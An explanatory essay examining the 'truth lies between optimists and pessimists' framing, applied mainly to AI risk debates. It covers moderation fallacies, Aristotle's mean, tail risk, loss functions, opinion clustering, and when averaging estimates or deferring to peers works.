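# The symmetric-extremes framing: placing the truth between optimists and pessimists, and what that does to reasoning about tail risks

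## What the framing claims, step by step

The symmetric-extremes framing presents a dispute as one between two camps that are equally mistaken in opposite directions, with the truth, or the right policy, somewhere between them. Commentators use it in arguments about dangers that are grave but uncertain, such as population growth, climate change, Covid-19 and artificial intelligence (AI). The optimists expect the danger to be small or manageable, while the pessimists expect it to be large. The commentator takes a position between them and thinks both go somewhat too far.

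In May 2026, the software developer Daniel Jalkut wrote on social media that everybody who is against AI is "too against it" and everybody who is for it is "too for it". The technology blogger John Gruber (2026) quoted the remark and agreed with it completely. It may well be a fair description of the mood of online arguments, but it would need a good deal of argument to serve as a guide to AI, and a single sentence can't provide that.

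### The five premises

The argument has five steps, which a made-up example helps to distinguish. A flood is coming to a river town. Optimists say the water will rise two metres above the bank, and pessimists say six.

1. *The dispute runs along one line with two ends.* This fails if the optimists are talking about the height of the water and the pessimists about the state of the sewers.
2. *The evidence for the two ends is about equally good, or equally poor.* Both camps may be forecasting the height of the water while only one of them has readings from the gauges upstream.
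3. *The truth lies between the two ends.* Both camps may have gauges and decent models, and the water may still rise to seven metres.
4. *The truth lies near the midpoint.* The water may rise to five and a half metres, which is between two and six but well away from four.
5. *So the right policy is the moderate one.* Four metres may be the best forecast there is, and a four-metre wall may still be a bad idea, because water coming over the top ruins the town and an extra metre of wall costs only some concrete.

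Each step can fail even if all the earlier ones hold, so confidence in the whole argument should fall with each step. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier steps are true, should give all five together only about a 33% chance (0.8^5). The moderate policy could still be right for some other reason, but then its defenders should state that reason.

Writers seldom assert every step. Miessler (2026), in *Finding the Middle in AI Narratives*, mainly claims that the truth lands in the middle. He compares predictions about AI and jobs to predictions about someone with terminal cancer. One group expects death within a couple of months, another expects the person to live another couple of decades, and in his experience the outcome falls somewhere in between. He tentatively suggests taking the median of everyone's guesses (the guess with as many above it as below),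 but concedes that this would have failed in early 2022, before ChatGPT. The cancer analogy also gives his claim little support, because "between two months and twenty years" covers nearly every possible outcome and so is a safe but almost uninformative prediction. The midpoint, about ten years, would be more specific, but it would be a bad prediction for most terminal patients.

The step from the framing to policy is clearest in Kevin Frazier's *The AI Future* (2026). Frazier sets prophets of doom against prophets of abundance, urges readers to "resist the pull of extremes", and arrives at a programme of pilot schemes, laws with expiry dates and mandatory reviews. These may be good ideas, but they suit problems that become apparent in time to be corrected, and whether AI's dangers are of that kind is part of what the camps disagree about. Frazier also counts Lina Khan among the voices of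 doom, although she put the chance of AI causing a cataclysm at around 15 percent when she was chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. Her estimate means that a cataclysm probably will not happen, so he is treating concern about an unlikely outcome as a prediction of it.

Some writers who take a middle position have independent reasons for it. Quartz, a business news site, contrasts two loud camps with a "boring middle" based on the work of the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology. On this view, AI will spread slowly, as electricity did. Factory owners needed years of experiment with layouts and training before electric power made them more productive. Whether or not this argument is right about AI, it would be just as strong if nobody held either extreme view. If the case for a middle position fails once the two extremes are removed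 from it, it depended entirely on the framing.

A writer can also dismiss both camps without recommending the middle. In *The False Choice*, Hopkins (2025) accuses both "accelerationists" and "critics" of treating unknowns as certainties, which implies that their evidence is equally poor. He proposes measuring what AI does to jobs, energy use and productivity, then adjusting policy. The results could fall anywhere between the two camps' positions, or match one of them.

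A moderate can reject the symmetry outright, reaching a more moderate forecast without supposing that the two sides are equally wrong. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) is sceptical that AI will soon automate its own improvement, reach superintelligence and transform the world within years. Yet he holds that the best sceptical arguments show, at most, that people who expect this are wrong about speed and scale, and he thinks they are right about the direction. He adds that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is conclusive, so the believers may be right about speed and scale too, and that this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions.

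### What the framing is easily confused with

People who favour the middle sometimes cite Aristotle, who held that every virtue of character lies between two vices, as courage lies between cowardice and rashness. His claim is about how to feel and act, not where the truth lies in a dispute, and he does not place virtue at the midpoint. If ten pounds of food are too much for someone and two are too little, he writes, a trainer will not therefore order six, the arithmetical middle (*Nicomachean Ethics* 1106a25). Six might be too little for Milo, a champion wrestler, and too much for a beginner. The right amount depends on the person and the circumstances, and some things, such as theft and murder, have no right amount.

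In Book 2 of the same work, Aristotle also says that one extreme is more in error than the other, and he advises anyone who cannot hit the mean to avoid the worse one. He tells people to pull against the error that tempts them most, as one straightens a bent stick by bending it the other way. A town that followed this advice about its river would ask which mistake was worse before looking for a midpoint.

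The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* discusses a juror who must decide a question of plain fact, whether the accused committed the crime. A good juror aims at a mean in the sense of weighing the testimony without being too credulous or too suspicious, but the answer the juror is looking for is not a quantity between two extremes. A perfectly balanced juror can therefore return a completely one-sided verdict.

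The argument to moderation is the fallacy of inferring that a position is right because it lies between two others. *False Compromise*, a Palomar College teaching page on logic, cites an 1816 joke by the essayist William Hazlitt about a critic who believes that "truth lies in the middle, between the extremes of right and wrong". The page also describes how, in August 2019, forecasters said that Hurricane Dorian might make landfall anywhere between Miami and Charleston, and a radio interviewer asked whether it would therefore probably hit Jacksonville, which is roughly halfway. The two ends of a range don't show which point between them is most likely. If the forecast had peaked at Jacksonville, that would have been the reason to worry there, not the city's position on the map. A dictionary of argumentation hosted by CNRS, the French national research centre, gives the political example of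 a speaker who takes attacks from the far left and the far right as proof that a policy is good.

Someone can describe the dispute as two extremes and a middle without reasoning badly if they have examined both camps' arguments, found each lacking and settled on a view between them. They commit the middle-ground fallacy when their only support for the view is that it lies in the middle.

False balance means presenting two sides as more evenly supported than the evidence warrants. It is a mistake about the second premise, and someone can make it without taking any of the later steps. A broadcaster who gives a fringe theory half of a programme creates false balance even if nobody on air suggests that the truth lies halfway. If the evidence supports both sides equally, the framing involves no false balance.

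Compromise settles conflicts between what people want, and it needs no claim about what is true. Palomar College points out that legislators usually have to take many interests into account to pass a law, and that everyone may get something and prefer an imperfect law to none. If half the town wants to spend £10 million on flood defences and the other half wants to spend nothing, £5 million may be a fair settlement. It does not follow that the water will rise half as high as the pessimists fear, and half a wall may protect nobody. Some things people fight over cannot be divided, and the CNRS dictionary gives the example of King Solomon, who offered to settle a quarrel over a baby by cutting it in two.

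The middle can still be a reasonable place to look. Few people have time to examine the evidence in every dispute they hear about, and discounting the loudest voices on both sides takes little effort and presumably often helps. The framing is best treated as a shortcut. When to rely on it depends on how often it leads to roughly the right answer and how much harm follows when it doesn't.

### Tail risk, fat tails, expected value and loss functions

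A *tail risk* is an outcome with a low or disputed probability and very large harm. Societies routinely plan for some of these. Quartz mentions stress tests that check whether banks could survive a financial crisis, and earthquake codes in cities that might not have an earthquake for decades. It argues that people who expect AI to be a normal technology can plan for the extremes too.

The *expected value* of a gamble is its average outcome weighted by probability, found by multiplying each outcome by its chance and adding the products. When the outcomes are harms, the sum is the expected loss. Suppose two rivers each flood at most once a year, and floods come in four sizes.

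| Damage | Chance per year, river A | Adds to expected loss, river A | Chance per year, river B | Adds to expected loss, river B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million | 10% | £100,000 | 10% | £100,000 |
| £10 million | 0.1% | £10,000 | 1% | £100,000 |
| £100 million | 0.001% | £1,000 | 0.1% | £100,000 |
| £1 billion | 0.00001% | £100 | 0.01% | £100,000 |
| Expected loss per year | | £111,100 | | £400,000 |

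In an ordinary year the two rivers look alike, because on both the most likely outcome is no flood and small floods are equally common. On river A, a flood ten times as damaging is a hundred times as rare, so big floods hardly affect the average damage. On river B it is only ten times as rare, so billion-pound floods add as much to the average as small ones do. River B has a *fat tail*: a probability distribution in which extreme outcomes are likely enough to affect the average greatly.

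Half of river B's expected loss comes from the two largest kinds of flood, which together have a 0.11% chance of occurring in any year. There is about a 90% chance that a hundred years of records would contain neither. Someone who relied only on those records would estimate the expected loss at about half its true size, even though the records were accurate.

A *loss function* is a rule stating how much each size and direction of error costs. Suppose the town's engineers think the water is equally likely to rise two, three, four, five or six metres. If every metre of error costs £1 million, whether the wall is too high or too low, the best wall is four metres high, with an expected loss of £1.2 million. A six-metre wall has an expected loss of £2 million. If each metre of shortfall instead costs £20 million, the expected loss with the four-metre wall rises to £12.6 million, while the six-metre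 wall's stays at £2 million, making it the best choice. The forecast hasn't changed, only the cost of building too low. Different costs can also favour the optimists. If the wall protects only a field, and each metre of unneeded wall costs £20 million against £1 million for a metre of shortfall, the town should build to two metres and accept that the field will sometimes flood.

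## Are there two camps on one line?

Views on AI don't fit on one line the way forecasts of a flood's height do, because the dispute covers several questions: how fast AI will advance, whether people can keep it under control, how large its benefits will be, and what governments should do about it. Labels like "optimist" and "pessimist" combine the answers. One person may be relaxed about AI because they expect it to cure most diseases under firm human control, and another because they expect progress to stall. Both count as optimists, although they disagree about how far AI will advance and how much good it will do.

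### Two questions and four positions

The made-up probabilities below are four people's answers to just the questions of speed and control. *Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every mental task.

| | Chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years | Chance that people could control it | Chance of losing control within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
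| Ada | 90% | 90% | 9% |
| Ben | 90% | 10% | 81% |
| Cleo | 10% | 90% | 1% |
| Raj | 10% | 10% | 9% |

The last column multiplies the chance that superintelligence arrives by the chance that people fail to control it. For Ben, that is 90% × 90%.

Ranking the four by the last column puts Cleo at the optimistic end, Ben at the pessimistic end, and Ada and Raj together at 9%, even though Ada and Raj give opposite answers to both questions. Ada wants the government to prepare for an economic upheaval within the decade. Raj doesn't think that is urgent and would rather use the time for research on controlling AI. A policy designed for "people who put the risk at 9%" could easily satisfy neither of them.

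The midpoint between Ben's and Cleo's answers is 50% on both questions, which none of the four believes. Someone who had never thought about either question would say roughly the same. The framing also does not determine what the middle risk is. Averaging Ben's and Cleo's answers to each question and then multiplying gives 25% (50% × 50%), while averaging their final figures gives 41%. Either number might be about right, but only evidence about speed and control could give a reason to believe it.

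### More camps than two

In *What the AI debate is really about*, the commentator Yglesias (2024) complains that few people fit either label. He says most people who raise safety concerns don't claim that humanity is doomed, and that nobody calls people who want to regulate power stations "electricity doomers". Most of their opponents, in his view, aren't especially hopeful about AI either. They doubt that superintelligence is coming, and they have the same arguments about AI that they had about crypto and social media. If he is right, the typical "optimist" is Cleo, not Ada. His claim is an impression from months of reading and conversation, not a count.

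The dispute over AI risk can fit poorly into two sides, as a 2023 debate shows. The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, asked whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, against the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell. *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how hard it was to reconcile LeCun's and Mitchell's arguments. LeCun expected enormous benefits and thought engineers would solve the problems along the way. Mitchell doubted that AI would become powerful enough to threaten humanity in the near term, and worried about job losses and disinformation. The post therefore divides the debate into "doomers", "boosters" such as LeCun and "realists" such as Mitchell, and suggests where each group would stand on other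 questions. AGI, in the last row, stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work.

| Claim | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| AI poses an existential threat | "Doomers" | "Boosters" and "realists" |
| Over-regulating AI is a bigger danger than under-regulating it | "Boosters" | "Doomers" and "realists" |
| Something like AGI is likely within five years | "Doomers" and "boosters" | "Realists" |

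Whether the camps fit on one line depends more on which of them agree on each question than on how many there are. Three camps can fit on one line, as left, centre and right do. But if each question divides the line at a single point, the middle camp always agrees with at least one of its neighbours, because one point can't separate it from both. In the table, each camp disagrees with both of the others once, so none of them can be the middle camp and no ordering of the three works.

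The post's author assigned people to camps and guessed how they would vote in hypothetical debates, so the table is better evidence of which positions are possible than of how many people hold them. One commenter objected that Bengio worries about both extinction and the concentration of power, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, seems fairly relaxed about power. The commenter also pointed out that the heads of the big AI companies publicly worry about extinction but are keen to build the technology. The author conceded that positions are easier to sort than people.

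Other writers have divided the debate differently. In the *Fortune* article *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*, Meyer (2023) counted at least three extreme positions, which would put "the middle" somewhere inside a triangle. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) criticise the division between "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety". People associate the first with bias and other existing harms, and the second with extinction. Both groups worry about AI, so their dispute differs from the one between optimists and pessimists, but in a later summary Bristow and colleagues apply the paper's general lessons to accelerationists and their cautious opponents too.

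Bristow and colleagues list nine issues on which people differ, including whether intelligence can be quantified, whether AI companies benefit from talk of extinction, and whether openly released models will pose a significant risk. Yes-or-no answers to nine questions allow 512 combinations. Probably nobody holds most of them, but it would be surprising if people held only two. The camps also don't divide along party lines. *A guide to the AI tribes* mentions that Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren ended up on the same side of an AI bill.

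By September 2026 this view had reached general news coverage. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide to the factions from the US broadcaster NPR, describes the battle over AI as "not a clash between two opposing sides" but a debate among many voices and ideologies. Its illustration shows Bannon alongside Timnit Gebru, who criticizes the harms AI already does, Geoffrey Hinton, who warns of extinction, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Ranking these four by pessimism would first require choosing which outcome to rank them on.

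### Opinions do cluster

Defenders of the single line can reasonably reply that although the questions may be separate in principle, people's answers to them tend to correlate, and a rough approximation is often good enough.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of AI experts, gives this some support. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Field describes two clusters in which beliefs about control, danger and policy went together. People with the "AI as controllable tool" view tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. They also wanted AGI sooner. People with the "AI as uncontrollable agent"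 view expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the survey as identifying "two polarized camps", which is a stronger claim than the survey's results support. Field's diagram of the clusters links two beliefs if their correlation is at least 0.25. At that level, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other (0.25²). Beliefs would also correlate if people were spread smoothly along a line instead of grouped into camps.

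The spread of the answers also suggests that respondents weren't split between two extremes. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers spread around their average, ranged from 1.03 to 1.32 across the nine statements. It would have been 2 if half the respondents had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed, and 1.41 if equal numbers had chosen each of the five answers. Respondents could still have clustered around "agree" and "disagree", though those are hardly extreme answers.

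Many respondents must also have held beliefs from both camps. 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, which Field counts as a "tool" belief, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, an "agent" belief. These add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both. The two beliefs are compatible, because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve some attention.

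The worried respondents' views on speed look more like those of enthusiasts. Safety researchers' average agreement that existing methods can produce AGI was 3.57 out of 5, compared with 2.29 for people working in industry. But safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme.

Field suspects that the beliefs cluster because of unfamiliarity with safety research. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so the survey can't show whether the worry or the familiarity came first. Respondents also read a short passage, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article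 that didn't mention extinction, and their opinions hardly changed in either case.

Legislatures provide better evidence that one line can summarise many disputes. The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal placed each member of the US Congress at a point on a left–right line, and for each vote they marked a cut between supporters and opponents. The line accounts for most members' individual votes, on subjects that have little obvious connection. It works because the two ends seldom unite against the middle, as they do in the LessWrong post's account of AI.

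But members of Congress belong to parties, which give them reasons to vote together on logically separate questions. Opinions on AI could come to cluster in the same way. Bristow and colleagues warn that stereotypes of two camps may become self-fulfilling. If so, the framing would cause some of the clustering, and that clustering couldn't be used to justify the framing.

Even a line that fits people's opinions perfectly describes only those opinions. Suppose everyone in the river town who fears the river also fears the sewers, because they all read the same newspaper, and everyone else fears neither. One line then captures local opinion completely, but the river may stay low while the sewers burst, an outcome that lies nowhere on the line. Clustering helps predict who will agree with whom, which may be all a journalist or a campaign manager needs, but it gives no reason to expect the truth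 at the midpoint.

### Two versions of one mistake

Some writers accept that there are two extremes but deny that they are opposites. Narayanan and Kapoor object in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that utopian and dystopian visions both tend to treat AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further in *The AI Con* (2025), rejecting both "AI doomers" and "AI boosters". In an interview for KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender said that the two groups look like opposite ends of a spectrum but are "two sides of the same coin". Both think AI is imminent and inevitable, but they differ over whether it will kill everyone or solve every problem.

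The argument has two premises: both camps assume that superintelligence is coming, and it isn't. The conclusion that both camps are wrong depends almost entirely on the second premise. If superintelligence isn't coming, each camp is wrong regardless of how it compares with the other, and if it is coming, they merely share a correct belief. A reader who wants to know whether it is coming can therefore skip the comparison and go straight to the arguments about that.

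In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that the slow spread of AI they expect does not depend on slow progress in capabilities, because habits, organisations and laws would still have to change. They also argue that people can control AI without first aligning it (giving it goals that match their own).

Bender and Hanna call "AI" a marketing term for a jumble of unrelated technologies. Bender adds that a language model only calculates which bits of words go with which others. Even if she is right that such a system understands nothing, that doesn't settle what it can do. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review, says their book describes AI capabilities accurately enough for 2020. Williams reports that in November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open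 problem in mathematics.

Bender and Hanna also say that talk of doom distracts from harm that is already happening. In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, and held her for eleven hours because a facial recognition system had matched her to footage of a thief who was not visibly pregnant. Her arrest is a strong reason to restrict facial recognition, but it has no bearing on whether superintelligence is possible. People can worry about both facial recognition and superintelligence.

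Pairing the camps has one legitimate use, which is to show that their dispute can't test what they both assume. Two people arguing over whether a guest will come by train or by car won't learn from the argument whether a guest is coming at all. But the pairing can also mislead, by making a shared assumption look like a quirk of fanatics. Ordinarily, when people who disagree about most things agree on something, that counts slightly in its favour. Hanna's answer is that the "boosters" and "doomers" are often the same people or move in the same circles, so their agreement may have a single origin. That is a fair reason to give their agreement less weight, though it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

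The pairing also leaves out many optimists. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, illustrate the two visions with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects abundance, and Yudkowsky, who fears extinction. The comparison fits those two. But if Yglesias is right that most optimists doubt superintelligence, they do not share the supposed mistake, and they agree with Narayanan and Kapoor on that question.

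Many readers have tried to find a middle position between Narayanan and Kapoor's view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and becomes superintelligent within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is surprisingly hard because each view consists of assumptions and predictions that support one another, so a mixture may contradict itself. They also expect that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly. This would help explain why opinions cluster, and it counts against choosing a
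 position halfway between the two views.

But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, and that someone can coherently accept one set without the other. Someone who expects slow economic change but doubts that AI will be easy to control has a view much like Raj's, so at least one mixed view is coherent. Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that their own position may be the middle ground people are looking for, on the grounds that they compare AI to electricity and only people in Silicon Valley would call that sceptical. Whether a view counts as moderate depends on which extremes the speaker has in mind.

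If Williams is right that the believers err at most about speed and scale, much of their shared belief is correct. Self-improvement would be slower than they expect, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the transformation of the world more gradual, but all three would still happen.

The argument about slow adoption fits his description well, since AI that takes decades to transform the economy still transforms it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI starts to drive its own improvement, but in September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to that. Just over a year later, Williams cited an assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that AI itself probably caused most of the current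 acceleration.

Williams's reply doesn't cover the whole dispute. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a response from the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses. Two are that society will adopt advanced AI slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits. A third, that superintelligence is impossible or close to meaningless, raises a disagreement about more than scale. The other three are about whether control is enough without alignment and which risks deserve preparation. The believers' predictions of self-improving AI, superintelligence and a transformed world don't address control. They could come true in a utopia or a catastrophe, so even if all three point in the right direction, they don't settle any of Ada and Ben's argument.

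## When averaging two opposed estimates works

Some disputes are about a single number, such as how many degrees the planet will warm or how high a river will rise. In those disputes, there is a good case for the framing's third premise, that the truth lies between the two ends. When two people estimate a number and know different things about it, the average of their estimates is often closer to the truth than either estimate, and it is never further from the truth than the two estimates are on average.

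### Bracketing

Suppose 80 people will turn up to a meeting. One organiser expects 60 and the other expects 110, so they miss by 20 and 30, and picking one of their estimates at random would miss by 25 on average. The midpoint, 85, misses by only 5 because one guess is too low and the other too high, so their errors mostly cancel. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, call it *bracketing* when two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth.

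If the organisers had guessed 100 and 140, both would have been too high. The midpoint, 120, misses the true figure of 80 by 40, which is the average of their two misses (20 and 60). Averaging here does as well as picking an organiser at random would on average. Someone who can't tell which organiser is the better judge therefore gains from averaging when the guesses bracket the truth and loses nothing when they don't.

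Larrick and Soll note that with bracketing the average must beat the average judge for any convex loss function, which roughly means one where each extra unit of error costs at least as much as the one before. For squared error there is an exact formula:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their midpoint. For the guesses of 60 and 110, the squared errors are 400 and 900, which average 650. Each guess is 25 away from 85, so the variance is 625. Subtracting the variance from 650 leaves 25, the square of the midpoint's error of 5. For 100 and 140, the formula gives 2,000 − 400 = 1,600, the square of 40. By this measure, averaging beats a random pick even without bracketing, because squaring gives large misses extra weight and the midpoint avoids the miss of 60.

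A wider gap between two estimates usually means larger individual errors, so the formula does not imply that more disagreement produces a better average. If the organiser who guessed 110 had guessed 200, the variance would rise from 625 to 4,900, and the midpoint would miss by 50 instead of 5.

People tend to underrate averaging. In Larrick and Soll's experiments, many participants wrongly believed that averaging two people's guesses is no better than picking one at random. Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people who learn someone else's estimate mostly either choose between it and their own or average the two. In their model, the better strategy depends on how likely a person is to spot the better judge, how much better that judge is, and how far the two judges' errors overlap. Averaging worked better in a wide range of conditions, but choosing works better when one judge is much better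 and it is easy to tell which.

This counts in favour of the moderate. Someone who sides with one camp in a public dispute is choosing one estimate instead of averaging the two, and most of us probably overestimate how well we can spot the better camp.

### How far bracketing gets you

Bracketing supports the third premise of the framing but not the fourth, that the truth lies near the midpoint. Guesses of 75 and 140 also bracket a true value of 80. Their midpoint, 107.5, misses by 27.5. That is slightly better than their average miss of 32.5, but more than five times the miss of 5 from the guess of 75. The midpoint of two guesses beats both of them only if they bracket the truth and the larger miss is less than three times the smaller. So even when optimists and pessimists err in opposite directions, the midpoint can be a poor choice if one camp is only slightly wrong.

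Yaniv (2012) treats an estimate as the sum of the truth, a random error and a constant bias, which is a person's tendency to guess too high or too low. If two people have no bias and their random errors are independent, their estimates should fall on opposite sides of the truth about half the time. If they share a bias, this will happen less often, and averaging won't remove the bias, just as averaging the readings of two thermometers in the same sunny window will still give a temperature that is too high.

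Optimists and pessimists presumably have opposite biases, which should make bracketing more common. This may be the best argument for the framing, since anyone who consults a known optimist and a known pessimist has a decent chance of getting estimates on either side of the truth. But we usually call people optimists or pessimists by comparing them with each other, not with the truth. The more pessimistic of two forecasters can still be too optimistic, as in the river town when the water rose to seven metres.

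The most famous success of averaging is Francis Galton's 1907 analysis of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox at a livestock fair in Plymouth. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198, an error of less than 1%. But Galton used the middle of all the guesses. The point halfway between the highest and the lowest would have depended on only two people, and averaging the views of the loudest optimist and the loudest pessimist has much the same problem.

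### Disagreeing with an equal

Philosophers have asked how much someone should change their view on learning that an equally good judge, or *epistemic peer*, has reached a different conclusion. Kelly (2006), who takes the term from the philosopher Gary Gutting, applies it to people who are equal in general virtues, such as intelligence and honesty, and in their exposure to the relevant evidence and arguments. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, instead counts your friend as your peer on a question if, before thinking it through, you would expect the two of you to be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed.

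Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, gives the example of five friends splitting a restaurant bill. He works out in his head that each person owes $43, and a friend gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right about equally often. Neither is tired, and neither has had more wine than the other. Christensen thinks he should now be roughly as confident in $45 as in $43, which is hard to deny. He would similarly say that two equally good weather forecasters who have studied the same data and put the chance of rain at 55% and 45% should each move towards the other's estimate.

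Elga uses a horse race to argue that you should give a peer's judgment the same weight as your own. You are confident that horse A won, your friend is equally confident that horse B did, and you had considered her as good a judge of races as you are. Suppose you could reasonably stay 70% confident that you were right. Then you could do the same after every disagreement, and after a long series of races you would be almost certain that you were the better judge, without checking any results. Since that is absurd, Elga concludes that your confidence should have dropped to 50% after the first race.

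He makes an exception to averaging for absurd answers. If your friend says that each person owes $280 for a modest dinner, you can be confident that she is wrong, because you would have said beforehand that answers that seem insane to you are usually wrong. The exception doesn't apply if she finds your answer just as insane and each of you was wrong in half of your past disputes of this kind. So when two camps each think the other sounds crazy, that impression is a weak reason for either to dismiss the other.

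Averaging two probabilities can be sensible, but that doesn't support believing in the midpoint between two outcomes. Christensen divides his confidence between $43 and $45, and he doesn't conclude that everyone owes $44, which would be right only if both calculations were wrong. Similarly, if one engineer says that a dam will hold and an equally good one says that it will burst, the people living below should take seriously a 50% chance that it bursts completely, rather than expect a partial failure.

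Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010), rejects the equal weight view. Suppose you and a peer have the same evidence, which supports a 20% chance that some hypothesis is true. You say 20%, but your peer misjudges the evidence and says 80%. On the equal weight view, you should both move to 50%. Kelly finds it implausible that you should move as far as your peer, given that you were right about the evidence. He also describes two people whose evidence supports 30%, but who misread it as supporting 70% and 90%. They average their estimates to 80%, which the equal weight view treats as reasonable even though neither of them had a good reason to go above 30%.

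Kelly holds that what people should believe depends on their total evidence, which includes the original evidence and the opinions of others. A mathematician who has found a valid proof should lose some confidence if colleagues independently reject it, but should still give the proof some weight. As more peers independently form opinions, those opinions matter more relative to the original evidence, and with enough peers they determine what people should believe.

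Elga could answer that people who have misread the evidence don't know it. A mistaken 80% feels just like a correct 20% to the person who holds it, so advice to stick with the right answer is hard to follow. Kelly agrees that people can't tell perfectly who has judged correctly, but he thinks they can tell to some extent. I'm inclined to think this disagreement matters less for the framing than the one case on which Elga and Kelly agree.

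An outsider may know only that two equally well-informed people put the chance of an event at 20% and 80%. Kelly accepts that 50% is then as reasonable as any other answer. Most people are in roughly this position on most public disputes, so this is a real defence of choosing the middle. But it applies only if the two sides are equally well informed, and it weakens as the outsider learns what their evidence is.

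Equal weight also applies to the disputants themselves less often than it first seems. Critics object that it would leave people without convictions, since nearly every controversial view has intelligent opponents. Elga replies that such opponents are seldom peers in his sense. He imagines Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of politics and disagree about abortion, as well as souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of those related questions, so even before considering abortion, she wouldn't think Beth as likely as herself to be right about it. King (2012), in *Disagreement*, likewise asks how often the people who disagree with us are our peers.

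Elga insists that everyone should still hear opposing arguments with an open mind, though his reply can look like permission to listen only to allies. He also thinks that equal weight requires much more deference than most people show. His reply is of little use to a bystander with no opinion about souls or rights, who has no such grounds for rating Beth's judgment lower. The bystander has to compare the two in some other way, such as by their records on questions that have since been settled.

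### When the answer lies outside both estimates

Even two honest and competent people can both estimate a probability too low, given what they know between them. Imagine 10,000 old dams, 1,000 of them faulty, so each has a 10% chance of being faulty. Two engineers inspect the same dam. One finds a crack and the other finds a leak.

| | Faulty dams | Sound dams | Chance that such a dam is faulty |
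|---|---|---|---|
| All dams | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Dams with a crack | 450 | 1,800 | 20% |
| Dams with a leak | 540 | 1,260 | 30% |
| Dams with both | 243 | 252 | 49% |

The engineer who found the crack puts the chance that the dam is faulty at 20%, and the one who found the leak puts it at 30%. Both are right, given what they have seen. Averaging gives 25%, but a dam with a crack and a leak has a 49% chance of being faulty. The table assumes that cracks and leaks are independent among faulty dams and among sound ones, so 45% of faulty dams and 20% of sound dams have a crack, whether or not they leak.

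In an example from Christensen, a doctor is 97% sure of a dose and then learns that an equally qualified colleague has independently reached 96% confidence in it. Averaging would make the doctor slightly less sure, but the colleague's opinion is clearly a reason to be more sure. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016), which borrows the example, calls this effect *synergy*.

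The calculation is easiest with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. The odds that a dam is faulty start at 1/9. The crack alone raises them to 1/4, which multiplies them by 2.25, and the leak alone raises them to 3/7, which multiplies them by about 3.86. Applying both multipliers to 1/9 gives odds of about 0.96, or a 49% chance.

The simplest version of Easwaran and colleagues' rule assumes that everyone starts at 50%. Estimates of 20% and 30% then both count as evidence that the dam is sound, and pooling them gives about 10%. The same two estimates can therefore give 10% or 49%, depending on the probability the engineers started with.

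The pooled figure falls between the two estimates only when the shared starting point does. If one inspection had lowered the chance of a fault from 10% to 2% and the other had raised it to 40%, pooling would give about 11%. The engineers' evidence would then pull in opposite directions, and the third premise would hold. Suppose instead that a sceptic and a worrier both start by giving some disaster a 1% chance, then find independent evidence that moves the sceptic to 5% and the worrier to 20%. Their evidence points the same way, even though they sound like opponents, and together it supports a chance of 57%.

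Such large jumps depend on the engineers having independent evidence. If both had examined the same crack, multiplying would count it twice. Easwaran and colleagues suggest giving people less weight when their opinions overlap, so two people whose opinions amount to one would each get half weight. Half weights bring the pooled figure for the dam down to about 25%, almost the same as the simple average. Averaging is therefore reasonable when two people have read the same evidence differently, but a poor choice when each has evidence the other lacks.

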